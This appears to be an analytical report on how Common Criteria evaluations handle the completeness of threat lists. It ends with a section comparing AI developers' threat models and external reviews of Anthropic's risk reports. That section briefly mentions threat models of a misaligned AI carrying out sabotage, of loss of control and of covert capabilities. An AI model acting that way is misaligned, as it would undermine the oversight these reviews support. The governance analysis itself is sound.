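The rule for demonstrable conformance is the most precise. The developer can show that the Security Target covers enough by showing that every event that would realise a threat or violate a policy in the profile would also realise a threat or violate a policy in the Security Target. The developer can therefore replace a threat with a policy, or a policy with a threat.

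The company might try this by replacing T1, an outsider who reads files in transit, with the policy "the server must encrypt network traffic". An outsider who bribes an employee for the key could still read the files even though the server obeys the policy. That event is in *P* but not in *S*, so the evaluator should reject the replacement. The policy "only the intended recipient can read network traffic" would cover that event.

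The reverse applies to the environment. Apart from assumptions on unrelated matters, the developer cannot require more of customers than the profile does, so any environment that meets the profile's assumptions must also meet the Security Target's. A file server conforms if it needs only the locked room assumed in the profile, but not if it also needs an armed guard to keep thieves away from the disks.

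None of these comparisons involves a threat outside *P*. If the profile omits ransomware, a Security Target can omit it too, under any of the three types.

### Assumptions that a profile rules out

The methodology illustrates the rules on assumptions with four examples, the last two of which it does not allow:

- A profile assumes that the environment protects the data sent to one of the product's interfaces. A developer whose product encrypts that data itself may drop the assumption, because the product is still secure in the environment that the profile describes.
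- A developer claims a firewall profile for a firewall that also provides a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between sites. The developer may add an assumption that the environment handles the VPN's keys securely, since the firewall profile has no threats or policies about those keys.
- A profile requires the product to provide a secure channel against people who read or alter data on an interface. The developer may not add an assumption that the environment protects the same data.
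- A developer who claims the firewall profile may not add an assumption that the firewall "is only connected to trusted devices".

A firewall is meant to filter traffic from untrusted devices. According to Common Criteria, assuming that those devices are trusted "would obviously remove essential threats". This is one of the few places where the methodology requires an evaluator to reject a clear and consistent assumption because of the threats it removes.

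However, the evaluator finds such conflicts by comparing the Security Target with the profile. If the profile itself had included the assumption that only trusted devices connect, and had left out the threat of untrusted traffic, every Security Target that followed it would contain the same assumption and the evaluator would find no conflict. Windows 2000 was in roughly this position, because its profile already included the assumption that users were friendly.

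A developer can also add an assumption about a harm that the profile never mentions. The file-server profile is about reading files and logging administrators' actions. Under strict conformance, the company could probably add an assumption that customers back up their files, because this would not cover any threat that the product must counter. Customers would then be responsible for recovering from ransomware, even though the document never mentions it.

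### How evaluators check the profile

Laboratories evaluate profiles as well as products, but they do not check whether a profile's threat list is complete. The relevant component is APE_SPD.1, where APE is the class of requirements for evaluating Protection Profiles. Its four work units match those for Security Targets almost word for word, so the evaluator again judges only whether the entries are present and clear. The main difference is a note that threats and policies tied to optional requirements also count.

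The profile itself is the only evidence for these work units. A firewall profile could therefore satisfy all four while assuming trusted devices and listing no threat from untrusted traffic, even though the same assumption would be unacceptable in a Security Target that claimed a better profile. A scheme might still object, or the evaluator might find the introduction misleading.

Part 1 of the standard gives the goal of evaluating a profile as demonstrating that it is "complete, internally consistent, and technically sound" and suitable as a template. The statement does not define "complete", but the word more likely means that the profile has all its parts and addresses every entry it contains than that it lists every relevant threat. The 1999 methodology used the word in a similar way for Security Targets, and APE_SPD.1 contains no step for finding a missing threat. An evaluator could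 still cite the statement when asking why a profile for file servers leaves out ransomware.

A threat missing from a profile can then also be missed in Security Targets based on it, because evaluators may reuse the results of the profile's evaluation. Common Criteria presents this reuse as an advantage, since it saves work and the first evaluation should already have found any errors or gaps. But if the first evaluators were never asked to look for missing threats, later ones have even less reason to look for them.

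Authors can also build profiles on other profiles. In the standard's example, a smart card profile claims conformance to one profile for the chip and another for the card's operating system. Profiles for payment cards, electronic passports and tachograph cards, which record a truck driver's hours, then build on the smart card profile. The authors at each stage may add threats, and those writing the passport profile may well think of some that the chip profile's authors did not. But a threat that the chip profile omits stays missing from all the profiles built on it unless someone notices.

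Combining profiles raises a similar problem. A Security Target can claim exact conformance to two profiles if each has the other on its list of permitted combinations, and it must then list exactly the threats from both. Suppose the company sells a file server with a built-in directory service. A new employee gets the same username as one who left, and inherits the old employee's files. The file-server profile may rely on the directory to identify users, while the directory profile may not address files. Because the threat arises only from the combination, it might be missing from both lists, and the company could not add it.

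Profile authors are supposed to analyse such combinations before permitting them. The profile's evaluator only has to confirm that the list of permitted combinations is present, and the methodology describes the use of that list as "a matter of policy".

### Guidance on finding threats

ISO/IEC 15446, the guide that Common Criteria recommends to authors, gives the most detailed advice on writing a threat list. Its 2008 draft second edition, *Guide for the production of Protection Profiles and Security Targets*, describes the problem definition as probably the most important part of the document and "the most dangerous to delegate to external contractors". If the problem definition is wrong, the rest of the document is wrong too, and a buyer may choose the wrong product because it has a valid certificate.

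The guide's method starts from the "informal security requirement", which is everything the organization already knows or has decided about its security problem, written down or not. The best source is a risk assessment, because it usually covers the whole problem and separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Other sources are weaker. Some organizations choose features to display a certificate, which makes it hard to give an honest reason for those features. Others require every product to be evaluated without deciding what it should protect against.

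The author then looks for threats in one of three ways. The first is a *threat tree*, which begins with a general statement, such as "someone harms the files", and splits it into more specific ones until each is concrete enough to list. ISO/IEC considers this the best documented technique, and it gives some confidence that no relevant threat is missing. The second is to search a database of generic threats, which most national schemes will supply on request. A database covers a wide range, but it can miss threats specific to the product or return so many that the author chooses among them arbitrarily. The third, simply thinking about the product, is best avoided because developers find it hard to think like attackers.

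ISO/IEC also suggests short standard lists for describing threats:

- **Agents:** attackers, authorised users, privileged users, administrators, and system owners or developers.
- **Adverse actions:** improper access, improper passing on of access rights, denial of legitimate access, and actions for which nobody can be held accountable.
- **Assets:** for a product like the file server, these might be users' data, the system's own data and the software.

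Combining the lists into a grid is a quick way to test the file server's threats, though the guide does not tell authors to do this. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. T1 and T3 both involve attackers with improper access to users' data, and T2 involves an authorised user with the same kind of access, so the company's three threats fill two combinations. The company could use A2 to set aside the 12 combinations that involve administrators, leaving 46 to consider. It could probably dismiss most of those quickly.

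Ransomware would be hard to miss this way, because no listed threat covers an attacker who denies legitimate access to users' data. The guide counts an intruder with a stolen password as an attacker, not an authorised user. The tampered update would also appear, as an attacker's improper access to the software.

The grid is less useful for finding new routes to a harm already on the list. The company might see that T1 and T3 cover attackers who read users' data and stop there, without thinking of an outsider who finds an old backup tape in a skip. Attack testing, by contrast, can find new routes but not missing harms. The standard lists don't cover everything either. Natural disasters, for example, have no agent of their own, and the guide advises authors to attribute them to the system's owner and developer or to "nature".

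Two of ISO/IEC's recommendations would make omissions easier to see. Authors should record *discounted* threats, which they considered and decided not to address, in a separate part of the assumptions. They should also write a rationale linking each entry in the problem definition to the informal requirement, to check that nothing has been lost. Without this rationale, they may not discover an omission until customers use the product and find it unsuitable.

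Both are optional, and ISO/IEC wants discounted threats listed separately so that evaluators know to ignore them when tracing objectives. The rationale is also limited because it compares the threat list only with what the organization already knew. If nobody at the company had heard of ransomware, the informal requirement and the threat list would both omit it and would still match.

Some of the advice could even shorten a list of threats. According to ISO/IEC, successful general-purpose profiles have historically specified few threats or none, and an author who finds many should ask whether the profile assumes too narrow a context. This makes sense for a profile meant for many kinds of customer, since a threat that matters in a bank may not matter in a school. But it can also give an author a reason to leave out a threat that matters to some of those customers.

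The third edition of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the production of protection profiles and security targets* (2017) is for documents written under the third edition of ISO/IEC 15408, which matches version 3.1 of the Common Criteria. The guide has not been updated for CC:2022. Its methods for finding threats should still apply with little change, but an author would need other sources for the newer rules on conformance.

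### What schemes can refuse

The Common Criteria gives schemes very little power to object to a threat list. Part 1 allows a scheme to decline evaluations based on a particular Security Target if that document calls for evaluation methods the scheme does not approve. A scheme that wants to refuse a Security Target because of its threats needs its own rule.

The Swedish and US schemes have handled this differently. In Sweden, a developer can write the threat list, but the certification body prohibits trivial or misleading problem definitions. A Swedish certifier could therefore tell the file-server company that buyers will expect protection against the destruction of files. That would depend on whether the certifier thought of ransomware and considered its absence misleading.

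The US scheme sets the list of threats before a vendor submits a product. Patel explains that it replaced the evaluation assurance levels with exact conformance, so that laboratories evaluate every product in a category against the same profile. The scheme also publishes profiles, and certification against them determines which products agencies can buy for national security systems. The file-server company could not bring its own list to an American laboratory or leave out a threat that the profile contains.

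This gives the US scheme much more power over developers than the Swedish one, but it uses that power when it approves a profile. If a profile omits ransomware, a validator reviewing one company's evaluation has no obvious ground for objecting, because the company has done exactly what the scheme required. The Swedish certifier can object each time it reviews a product, but it has less time for each product than a technical community has for a profile.

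A fixed list can also suit a product badly. Patel describes cases in which a profile assumes a self-contained appliance, but the product is a software agent that depends on the computer it runs on. The developer cannot fix this by rewording the Security Target, because exact conformance does not allow it. According to Patel, such problems usually arise because the developer chose the profile to gain access to a market and only later compared it with the product. An agent faces different threats from an appliance, since whoever controls the host computer may also control the agent. A developer that forced an agent into the profile could therefore end up with a list that includes irrelevant threats and omits relevant ones.

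### What the buyer has to do

The buyer is the last party who can notice a missing threat, and is sometimes the best placed to do so. ISO/IEC notes that developers of off-the-shelf products may know little about the environments in which customers will use them. A hospital, for example, knows that it stores patient records, that staff need them at any hour, and that criminals have reason to hold them to ransom.

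To follow the standard's advice and compare the problem definition with its own security problem, the hospital should start from its own risks, not from the company's list, because a reader who goes through T1, T2 and T3 in turn will probably find each of them reasonable. A short comparison might look like this:

| The hospital's risk | Entry in the Security Target | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
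| A member of staff reads records without permission | T2 | Rely on the certificate, if the environment also matches |
| Someone alters a patient's recorded allergies | None | Ask the company, or look for a product that claims protection |
| Criminals encrypt all the records | None | Keep separate back-ups and test them |
| An administrator sells records | None, because A2 excludes it | Screen administrators and have someone else review the logs |

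The hospital may still buy the file server. Common Criteria describes evaluation results as something buyers can use to decide which risks to accept, so a missing threat need not rule out a product. But the hospital needs to know that the certificate gives no assurance about three of its four risks.

Buyers can also check the environment by means outside the evaluation. The standard gives two examples. If a product must be reachable from untrusted networks only through one file-transfer protocol, the buyer can install an evaluated firewall and configure it to allow only that protocol. If the product relies on administrators not to behave maliciously, the buyer can write penalties for malicious behavior into the administrators' contracts.

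Patel writes that buyers rarely check whether a certificate excludes the parts of a product they rely on, although a Security Target has to describe what the evaluation covers. Noticing that a threat is missing is harder than reading that description, and many buyers lack the expertise to do it. Without a record of discounted threats, the hospital cannot tell whether the company considered ransomware and left it out or overlooked it.

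The comparison can also go out of date. When someone finds a new vulnerability in a certified product, Common Criteria allows the developer to correct the product or to change the Security Target "in a way that excludes the newly identified vulnerabilities" from the evaluation. Either change can invalidate the old results, and the developer needs a re-evaluation to keep the assurance. If researchers showed that they could tamper with the file server's updates, the company could repair the update mechanism, or it could have the product re-evaluated with an added assumption that customers obtain updates safely. The new certificate might look much like the old one, so a buyer who compared the threats two years earlier would have to read the new Security Target.

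Large buyers can avoid much of this work by writing the list themselves. Under the Common Criteria process, an organization writes its security needs into a profile, has the profile evaluated and publishes it. A developer then builds or adapts a product to meet the profile, and the organization can be confident that the product meets the needs it described. A government or a large corporation may have enough purchasing power to make developers follow its profile. A single hospital probably does not, and would have to join with others or accept a list written for someone else.

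## Arguments for and against leaving completeness out of the evaluation

A hospital that finds most of its risks missing from a Security Target could blame the standard, because the laboratory passed the document without looking for them. The case against the standard has three premises:

1. Buyers read a certificate as a statement about the threats they actually face.
2. The developer chooses the list of threats, and also chooses and pays the laboratory.
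3. Nobody inside the evaluation has the job of judging whether the list is complete.

If all three are true, a certificate can mislead a buyer even though the developer, the laboratory and the scheme followed every rule.

### Whether buyers misread certificates

Common Criteria defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a product meets its functional requirements. This is narrower than confidence that the product will withstand every threat its owner faces, and buyers may not notice the difference. According to Patel, a buyer who hears that certified products undergo vulnerability analysis will imagine skilled attackers working for weeks. Patel also argues that the certificate reduces everything the laboratory learned to one bit, "certified".

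*Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 economic analysis by Anderson and Fuloria, gives an example from FIPS 140, a separate US standard for cryptographic equipment. The IBM 4758, a device that protects cryptographic keys, was the first product to get the standard's highest rating. Anderson and others found that they could extract keys by attacking its software. Most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate covered only the hardware.

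Another of their examples is Oracle, which had several products evaluated under the Common Criteria and advertised its products as "unbreakable". Researchers soon found vulnerabilities, but senior Oracle staff considered the campaign a huge sales success.

This evidence makes the first premise plausible, but none of it comes from a survey of buyers. Some buyers may not infer anything from a certificate. A US agency that buys for a national security system needs a certified product whatever its staff think of the threat list. In that case, the people most at risk of being misled are those who wrote the purchasing rule.

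### Who chooses the list and pays the laboratory

Anderson and Fuloria explain certification with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer $1,500, but owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and nearly all the cars left on the market are lemons. A certificate could solve this problem by showing buyers which cars are good.

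A certificate can signal quality only if it costs a good seller less to get than it costs a bad one. The threat list in a Common Criteria evaluation has nearly the opposite effect, because a longer, more honest list costs the developer more. Buyers who check only whether a product is certified cannot tell an honest list from a trimmed one.

Anderson and Fuloria also describe American high-security locks, which met standards requiring them to resist picking for a set time. The standards did not cover bumping, in which a burglar puts a specially cut key into the lock and taps the key with a soft hammer. According to the paper, the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could deal with fairly easily. The testing organization later set up a task force to rewrite the standards.

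Vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, so they can look for a lenient one. In the late 1990s, the UK and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Rejecting the result would have undermined confidence in the UK's own laboratories, and the UK government accepted it. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities people later found in the products it had evaluated.

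Critics of the system selected these cases, and the licensing claim is now old. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, also funded the research of one of the paper's two authors, and the paper advises against imposing the Common Criteria on that industry.

Payment also matters less to completeness than it might seem. Even a laboratory that worked for the government would have to pass the file server with ransomware missing from its list of threats, because no work unit would be grounds for failing it. The conflict of interest would matter more if evaluators had to judge completeness, since developers could then choose a laboratory that rarely found anything missing. The second premise is therefore partly an argument against requiring evaluators to judge completeness.

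### Whether anyone else inside the evaluation does the job

The laboratory does not have to look for missing threats, but the scheme might, for example under the Swedish rule against misleading problem definitions. However, a scheme sees much of an evaluation through documents that others wrote. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts, ten of whom worked with the Common Criteria. One who oversaw laboratories said that without design evidence, vendors' sound and unsound arguments "look the same" to the overseer. A threat missing from all the documents would presumably be even harder to notice.

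Iceland's national medical database, set up in the late 1990s, is close to an example of the problem that critics of the standard describe. According to Anderson and Fuloria, its Security Targets included standard protections such as passwords and audit but avoided considering inference controls in detail. These controls stop someone from combining permitted queries to learn about an individual patient. Anderson and Fuloria criticise the choice of security policy and of a laboratory with little relevant expertise, but they do not accuse anyone of breaking the standard's rules. Anderson had publicly criticised these Security Targets in 2001, so this is one side's account of a dispute.

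### What the 2013 analysis found unsupported

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, tested the Common Criteria more systematically. They treated the standard as an argument, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and the required evidence at the bottom. They then looked for steps that did not follow and checked whether each problem was in the standard or in their own reconstruction.

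The main claim was that the product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". They drew it from a diagram in the first part of the standard, because they wanted to test the conclusion that users would like to reach. One researcher found 173 issues over several weeks. After discarding 52 at the final check, the authors were left with 121:

- 60 cases of missing or inadequate evidence;
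- 28 misleading or inadequate explanations;
- 33 other issues, mainly vague wording.

They describe 15 of the 121 in detail. Ten of these concern evidence:

| What the evaluation should establish | What Graydon and Kelly found missing |
|---|---|
| The product meets its functional requirements | Tests of the whole system against those requirements |
| Tests exercise the software's internals | A minimum amount of code that the tests must cover |
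| Formal proofs at EAL7 are correct | Evidence that the proofs and proof-checking tools are sound |
| The assurance requirements are adequate | Any need for a convincing explanation of the choice |
| The formal model of the security policy is correct | Evidence that it matches the functional requirements |
| The security problem definition is clear | An instruction to judge its clarity |
| The design resists tampering and bypass | A statement of how much resistance is enough |
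| The product came from the source code supplied | Complete evidence that the developer built it from that code |
| Coding guidelines prevent defects | Evidence that they are fit for purpose |
| Development tools work correctly | Evidence beyond a clear definition of each tool |

The other five concern unclear objectives for the functional specification and for testing, and undefined terms such as "tested" and "methodical".

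The 15 examples do not include the completeness of the threat list, so the paper does not directly support the claim that leaving it out is a defect. But the main claim, that the product minimises the risk to assets, does seem to depend on completeness. Evaluators can establish that the product counters each *listed* threat. To conclude that it minimises the risk, they also need to know that the listed threats account for most of it.

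A defender could reply that Graydon and Kelly chose too broad a claim. If the certificate supports only the claim that the product meets its functional requirements, the argument does not need a complete threat list. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the standard by its stated guarantees or by how people use it, and Graydon and Kelly deliberately judged it by how people use it.

Their study was also limited to version 3.1 as it stood in 2009 and left out the evaluation methodology, which does require evaluators to judge whether policies and assumptions are clear. The finding about clarity therefore applies more strongly to the standard's text than to an actual evaluation. The researcher who did the analysis was not a security specialist, although the authors argue that this made him less likely to find interesting issues.

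### The case for leaving completeness out

The defence has four premises:

1. Completeness has no agreed test.
2. Verdicts must be repeatable across laboratories if other countries are to recognise them.
3. The right list of threats depends on how the buyer will use the product.
4. The standard openly warns its readers to check what the evaluation covered.

A defender concludes from these points that evaluators should leave the choice of threats to the people who write the list and those who use the product.

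The lack of an agreed test for threat completeness is a difficulty, but evaluators already make other judgements without one. Under version 3.1, they had to determine that a functional specification was an "accurate and complete instantiation" of the requirements, and Graydon and Kelly point out that the standard did not specify how. This kind of completeness is easier to judge, though, because the evaluator can compare the specification with a list of requirements.

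A closer parallel is the requirement on security at the developer's site, which applies from EAL3 upwards. The developer's documents must describe *all* the physical, procedural, personnel and other measures necessary to protect the product's design. The evaluator has to decide whether the description is complete without a finished list to compare it with. The parallel is imperfect because an evaluator can visit a developer's site but not every future customer.

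### Whether verdicts have to be repeatable

Repeatability matters because more than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which members accept one another's certificates. If a German laboratory failed file servers that lacked protection against ransomware and a Spanish one passed them, developers would have their products evaluated in Spain, and buyers could not compare the results.

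However, the interviews by Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the present system is not very repeatable. Participants said that practice differs between the US and Europe, and reported particular difficulty with complex products and with evaluations at the standard's assurance levels. Two thought mutual recognition did not work, and another thought it infeasible for political and economic reasons. The interviews record a few people's impressions and do not measure how often laboratories disagree.

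This evidence can support either side. If evaluators already disagree about evidence in front of them, they will probably disagree more about missing threats. But if disagreement were reason enough to drop a judgement, evaluators would also have to drop several that the standard requires.

A participant in the study explained that American policymakers had moved away from reviewing source code because it was risky for vendors and expensive for laboratories, and gave "no sense of consistency". They turned instead to Protection Profiles with prescribed tests, giving up some depth to make results more consistent.

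Certification of aircraft software under the standard DO-178C offers another approach. Interviewees described position papers, continuous training and yearly meetings of evaluators from different countries, and had a much better opinion of its consistency. This is probably partly due to the subject, since they felt they could assess safety properties more objectively in the source code, for example by measuring how much of it the tests cover. Threat lists have no such measure, but shared examples of missing threats could help evaluators agree on the obvious ones.

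Graydon and Kelly consider a similar objection to judging the clarity of a problem definition: reviewers might reach different answers. They reply that "imperfect evidence is more convincing than no evidence". This is a good reason to record a judgement, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether a product passes. A developer who fails at one laboratory could try another. Publishing a list of possibly missing threats without a verdict would still inform buyers, and would give developers less reason to try another laboratory.

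### Whether buyers can take responsibility

No single threat list suits every buyer, and the evaluator knows no more than the developer about each customer's circumstances. Supporters of leaving completeness out of the evaluation therefore argue that each buyer should judge whether the list is complete.

Graydon and Kelly discuss this defence as it applies to the developer's choice of assurance requirements, and accept that only users know the risks in each application. But the standard requires the developer to explain the choice and the laboratory to evaluate the document containing that explanation. This creates a false impression that someone judged the requirements appropriate for the kind of use the document describes. The same reasoning applies to the threat list, which appears in the same evaluated document.

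The developer's description also narrows the question. An evaluator does not have to consider every possible customer to ask whether a file server for office networks should protect files from destruction. Nearly every office would want that, though offices differ in how much protection they need.

Leaving buyers to judge whether the list of threats is complete works best when they would also suffer the loss. Anderson and Fuloria argue that owners of industrial plants are in this position, since they know their systems well and are liable if a saboteur causes damage. A bank, by contrast, chooses its payment system but in some countries can pass the cost of fraud on to customers by arguing that the use of the correct PIN proves negligence or complicity. Those customers have no say in which threats are on the list and may never learn that it exists.

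Researchers used a paperclip to break PIN-entry devices that Patel calls certified. Anderson and Fuloria explain that the devices were only "Common Criteria Evaluated". A laboratory had evaluated them against a banking-industry profile, but the bankers' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential, so outsiders could not read the evaluation. GCHQ, the British agency that regulated the laboratories, disclaimed responsibility. The profile did include tampering, and required an attack on one device to cost at least $25,000. The case is therefore evidence that the standard's name was misused, not that the threat list was incomplete.

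### Whether the warnings are enough

The 2026 ISO/IEC edition of the standard advises evaluation authorities to check products, properties and methods carefully to determine that an evaluation "provides meaningful results". It also advises purchasers to consider whether the product suits their situation. The 2022 edition gives the same advice in nearly the same words.

The advice to authorities is the closest the introduction comes to making someone inside the system responsible for the threat list. An authority that followed it might well ask whether secrecy alone is a meaningful property to evaluate in a file server. But the advice does not mention threats or include criteria for deciding what is meaningful.

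Both editions also leave out *accreditation*, the process by which someone authorises a product for use in its full operational environment. The accreditor uses the evaluation results as one input and has to make separate provision for the rest. An organisation with a competent accreditor can therefore compare the threat list with its own risks before it installs the product, but a small firm that buys a file server may have nobody in that role.

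Because the standard contains these warnings, it cannot fairly be accused of concealing its limits. But only people who read the standard see them. A buyer who sees "certified" in a product catalogue does not see the warnings there.

### Proving completeness, judging it and choosing the judge

Defenders of the omission can mean three different things:

- nobody can *prove* that a threat list is complete;
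- nobody can *judge* whether a threat list is complete;
- the evaluator is the *wrong person* to judge it.

Completeness should not be left out of the evaluation merely because nobody can prove it. There is no finite catalogue of everything that an attacker, an accident or a careless user might do. But evaluators cannot prove that a product has no vulnerabilities either, and the methodology still requires them to search for some, to a stated depth. It is also much easier to show that a list of threats is incomplete than that it is complete, since one relevant missing threat is enough.

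Evaluators and certifiers can sometimes judge completeness, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. The methodology already has evaluators reject the trusted-devices assumption for firewalls, and Sweden's scheme expects its certifiers to recognise a misleading problem definition. People would probably disagree about borderline omissions, but they could still recognise clear ones.

To defend leaving completeness out of the evaluation, it is enough to argue that the evaluator is the wrong judge of it, and there are good arguments for this. Evaluators may not know the customers' environments, and the developer pays their employer. According to Ferreira and colleagues, they usually arrive after the developer has finished the product, often when sales are on hold until the certificate is issued, so they have little influence on the design. Some already produce evidence on vendors' behalf.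 An evaluator who suggested threats and then assessed the resulting list would be partly checking their own work.

On the other hand, an evaluator who has attacked twenty file servers may be better at spotting a missing threat than a hospital buying its first. The argument that others can judge completeness better also supports leaving it out of the evaluation only if those others exist and do the work. Whoever writes a Protection Profile, an active scheme or a large buyer may do so. When a developer writes its own list of threats, the scheme accepts it without question and the customers are small firms, it is quite possible that nobody checks whether the list is complete.

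Even if the evaluator should not decide whether the list is complete, the standard could require better evidence about how the developer compiled it. Graydon and Kelly apply the principle "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", under which a standard should require every useful kind of evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk multiplied by the expected gain in confidence. For the file server, a threat tree and a record of the threats the company had considered and rejected would probably cost little compared with the rest of the evaluation, and might have led someone to consider ransomware.

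Graydon and Kelly note that users can require missing evidence without waiting for a new edition of the standard, because it lets authors define *extended* requirements. A Protection Profile could use one to require the developer to submit its threat analysis and the evaluator to examine it. The evaluator would then check how the developer looked for threats, without certifying that it found them all. Checks on process can turn into box-ticking, a weakness that Anderson and Fuloria criticise in certification generally. For example, a company could fill in a threat tree after deciding what to leave out.

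## What outside reviewers check in AI developers' threat models

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also publish documents about the threats they mean to guard against. These documents contain *threat models*, which describe who or what could cause serious harm with or through the company's system, and by what steps. As with a Security Target, the developer writes the list of threats, and outside reviewers start from it.

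No single standard governs these reviews, so a reviewer's job depends on the law, policy or agreement behind it. Some reviewers check whether the developer followed its own document (*adherence*), while others judge whether the document was good enough (*adequacy*). Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and carries out the tests, but never considers cyberattacks. It passes a test of adherence, however much damage the cyberattacks could do, and only a reviewer who judges adequacy has grounds to object.

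### Where the developers' lists come from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its voluntary safety policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It lists four capabilities that would call for stronger protections:

- helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
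- standing in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones;
- acting as a misaligned AI in a high-stakes setting, where the system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating research and development in important fields, including AI itself.

Some of these descriptions are more detailed than Common Criteria requires. Evaluators of a Security Target must accept "an outsider" as a threat agent, whereas Anthropic describes the well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. This detail lets readers see whom the protections are meant to stop.

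Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, added Risk Reports, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report must document the threat models and the company's "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" it assesses, and Common Criteria has no equivalent to the second requirement.

OpenAI also uses explicit criteria. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, it tracks a category of risk if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes the tracked categories less complete, since a serious threat may be hard to measure. OpenAI puts some of these threats in a separate group for further research.

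Google DeepMind starts with ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum capability needed for each. The table compares version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, with the other two companies' lists and the European Union's code of practice.

| Threat | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
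| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No separate entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Yes | For further research | Yes, as an early approach | Yes |

A gap in a column is not necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic deals with some other harms through its usage policy and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. But a reviewer who checks only whether Anthropic followed the Responsible Scaling Policy would have no reason to ask about the missing rows.

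### Two reviews in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of review. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This review should focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and that the report included criteria for choosing threats, but would not have to decide whether the criteria were good.

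The external review of a Risk Report goes much further. Reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions and publish their comments, which must cover four matters:

- whether the report has enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning is;
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claims, and why;
- what else would reduce the risks.

This review is mostly about adequacy, and a reviewer could use it to ask all five questions that this report asked about the file server's Security Target. If a threat model is vague about the attacker, the developer's report lacks information. If it has no effective safeguard, or contradicts another part of the developer's report, the reasoning is weak. A reviewer who thinks a threat is unrealistic or missing can record a disagreement.

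However, nothing on the list requires reviewers to look for missing threats. They have to assess the report's key claims, so they are most likely to check whether the threat model is complete if the developer claims that it is.

Anthropic made something close to that claim in August. The argument about misaligned AI in its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". That part of the report also has a section on considerations outside its scope. A Common Criteria developer doesn't have to defend its list of threats, but Anthropic has made the quality of its threat modelling a step in its argument that a reviewer can accept or reject. This step takes up about two pages, compared with about nine for the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The claim about threat modelling is in the part on misalignment,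 so it doesn't establish that the report as a whole has the right threat models.

Dividing a report among reviewers makes a missing threat harder to notice. Anthropic may send different sections to different reviewers, provided that at least one reviewer sees each section, so specialists can review what they understand best. But judging whether the list of threats is complete requires reading all the sections together, and a specialist who reads only about automated research has little reason to ask why there is no section on cyberattacks. The same problem arises in Common Criteria when a product combines two Protection Profiles.

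### Who decides when a review is compulsory

The policy requires a full external review only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust must also judge that the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

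People inside or close to the company therefore decide whether the duty applies. The Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside the board, provides a partial check. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

The rules for choosing Anthropic's reviewers are stricter in one respect than those for Common Criteria laboratories, which developers normally pay. Reviewing organizations, individual reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers must also have no family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic should avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.

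However, the reviewer cannot block the developer's decision, whereas a Common Criteria product gets no certificate if its Security Target fails. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a Risk Report, and the external reviewer has 30 days from receipt to comment. Anthropic hopes to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but does not yet require it. It describes external review as an experiment because no established organizations or procedures for it exist.

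*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, described the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. External reviewers can reduce that reliance if they see evidence beyond the report, but whether they have seen such evidence has varied a great deal.

### What METR was asked and what it found

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and the risks they pose, has published several reviews assessing the arguments in Anthropic's reports. METR would have more freedom to choose which threats to consider if it built its own case about the risk.

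The earliest review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, and METR agreed with the risk assessment.

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Ruling this out, the company wrote, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version of 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

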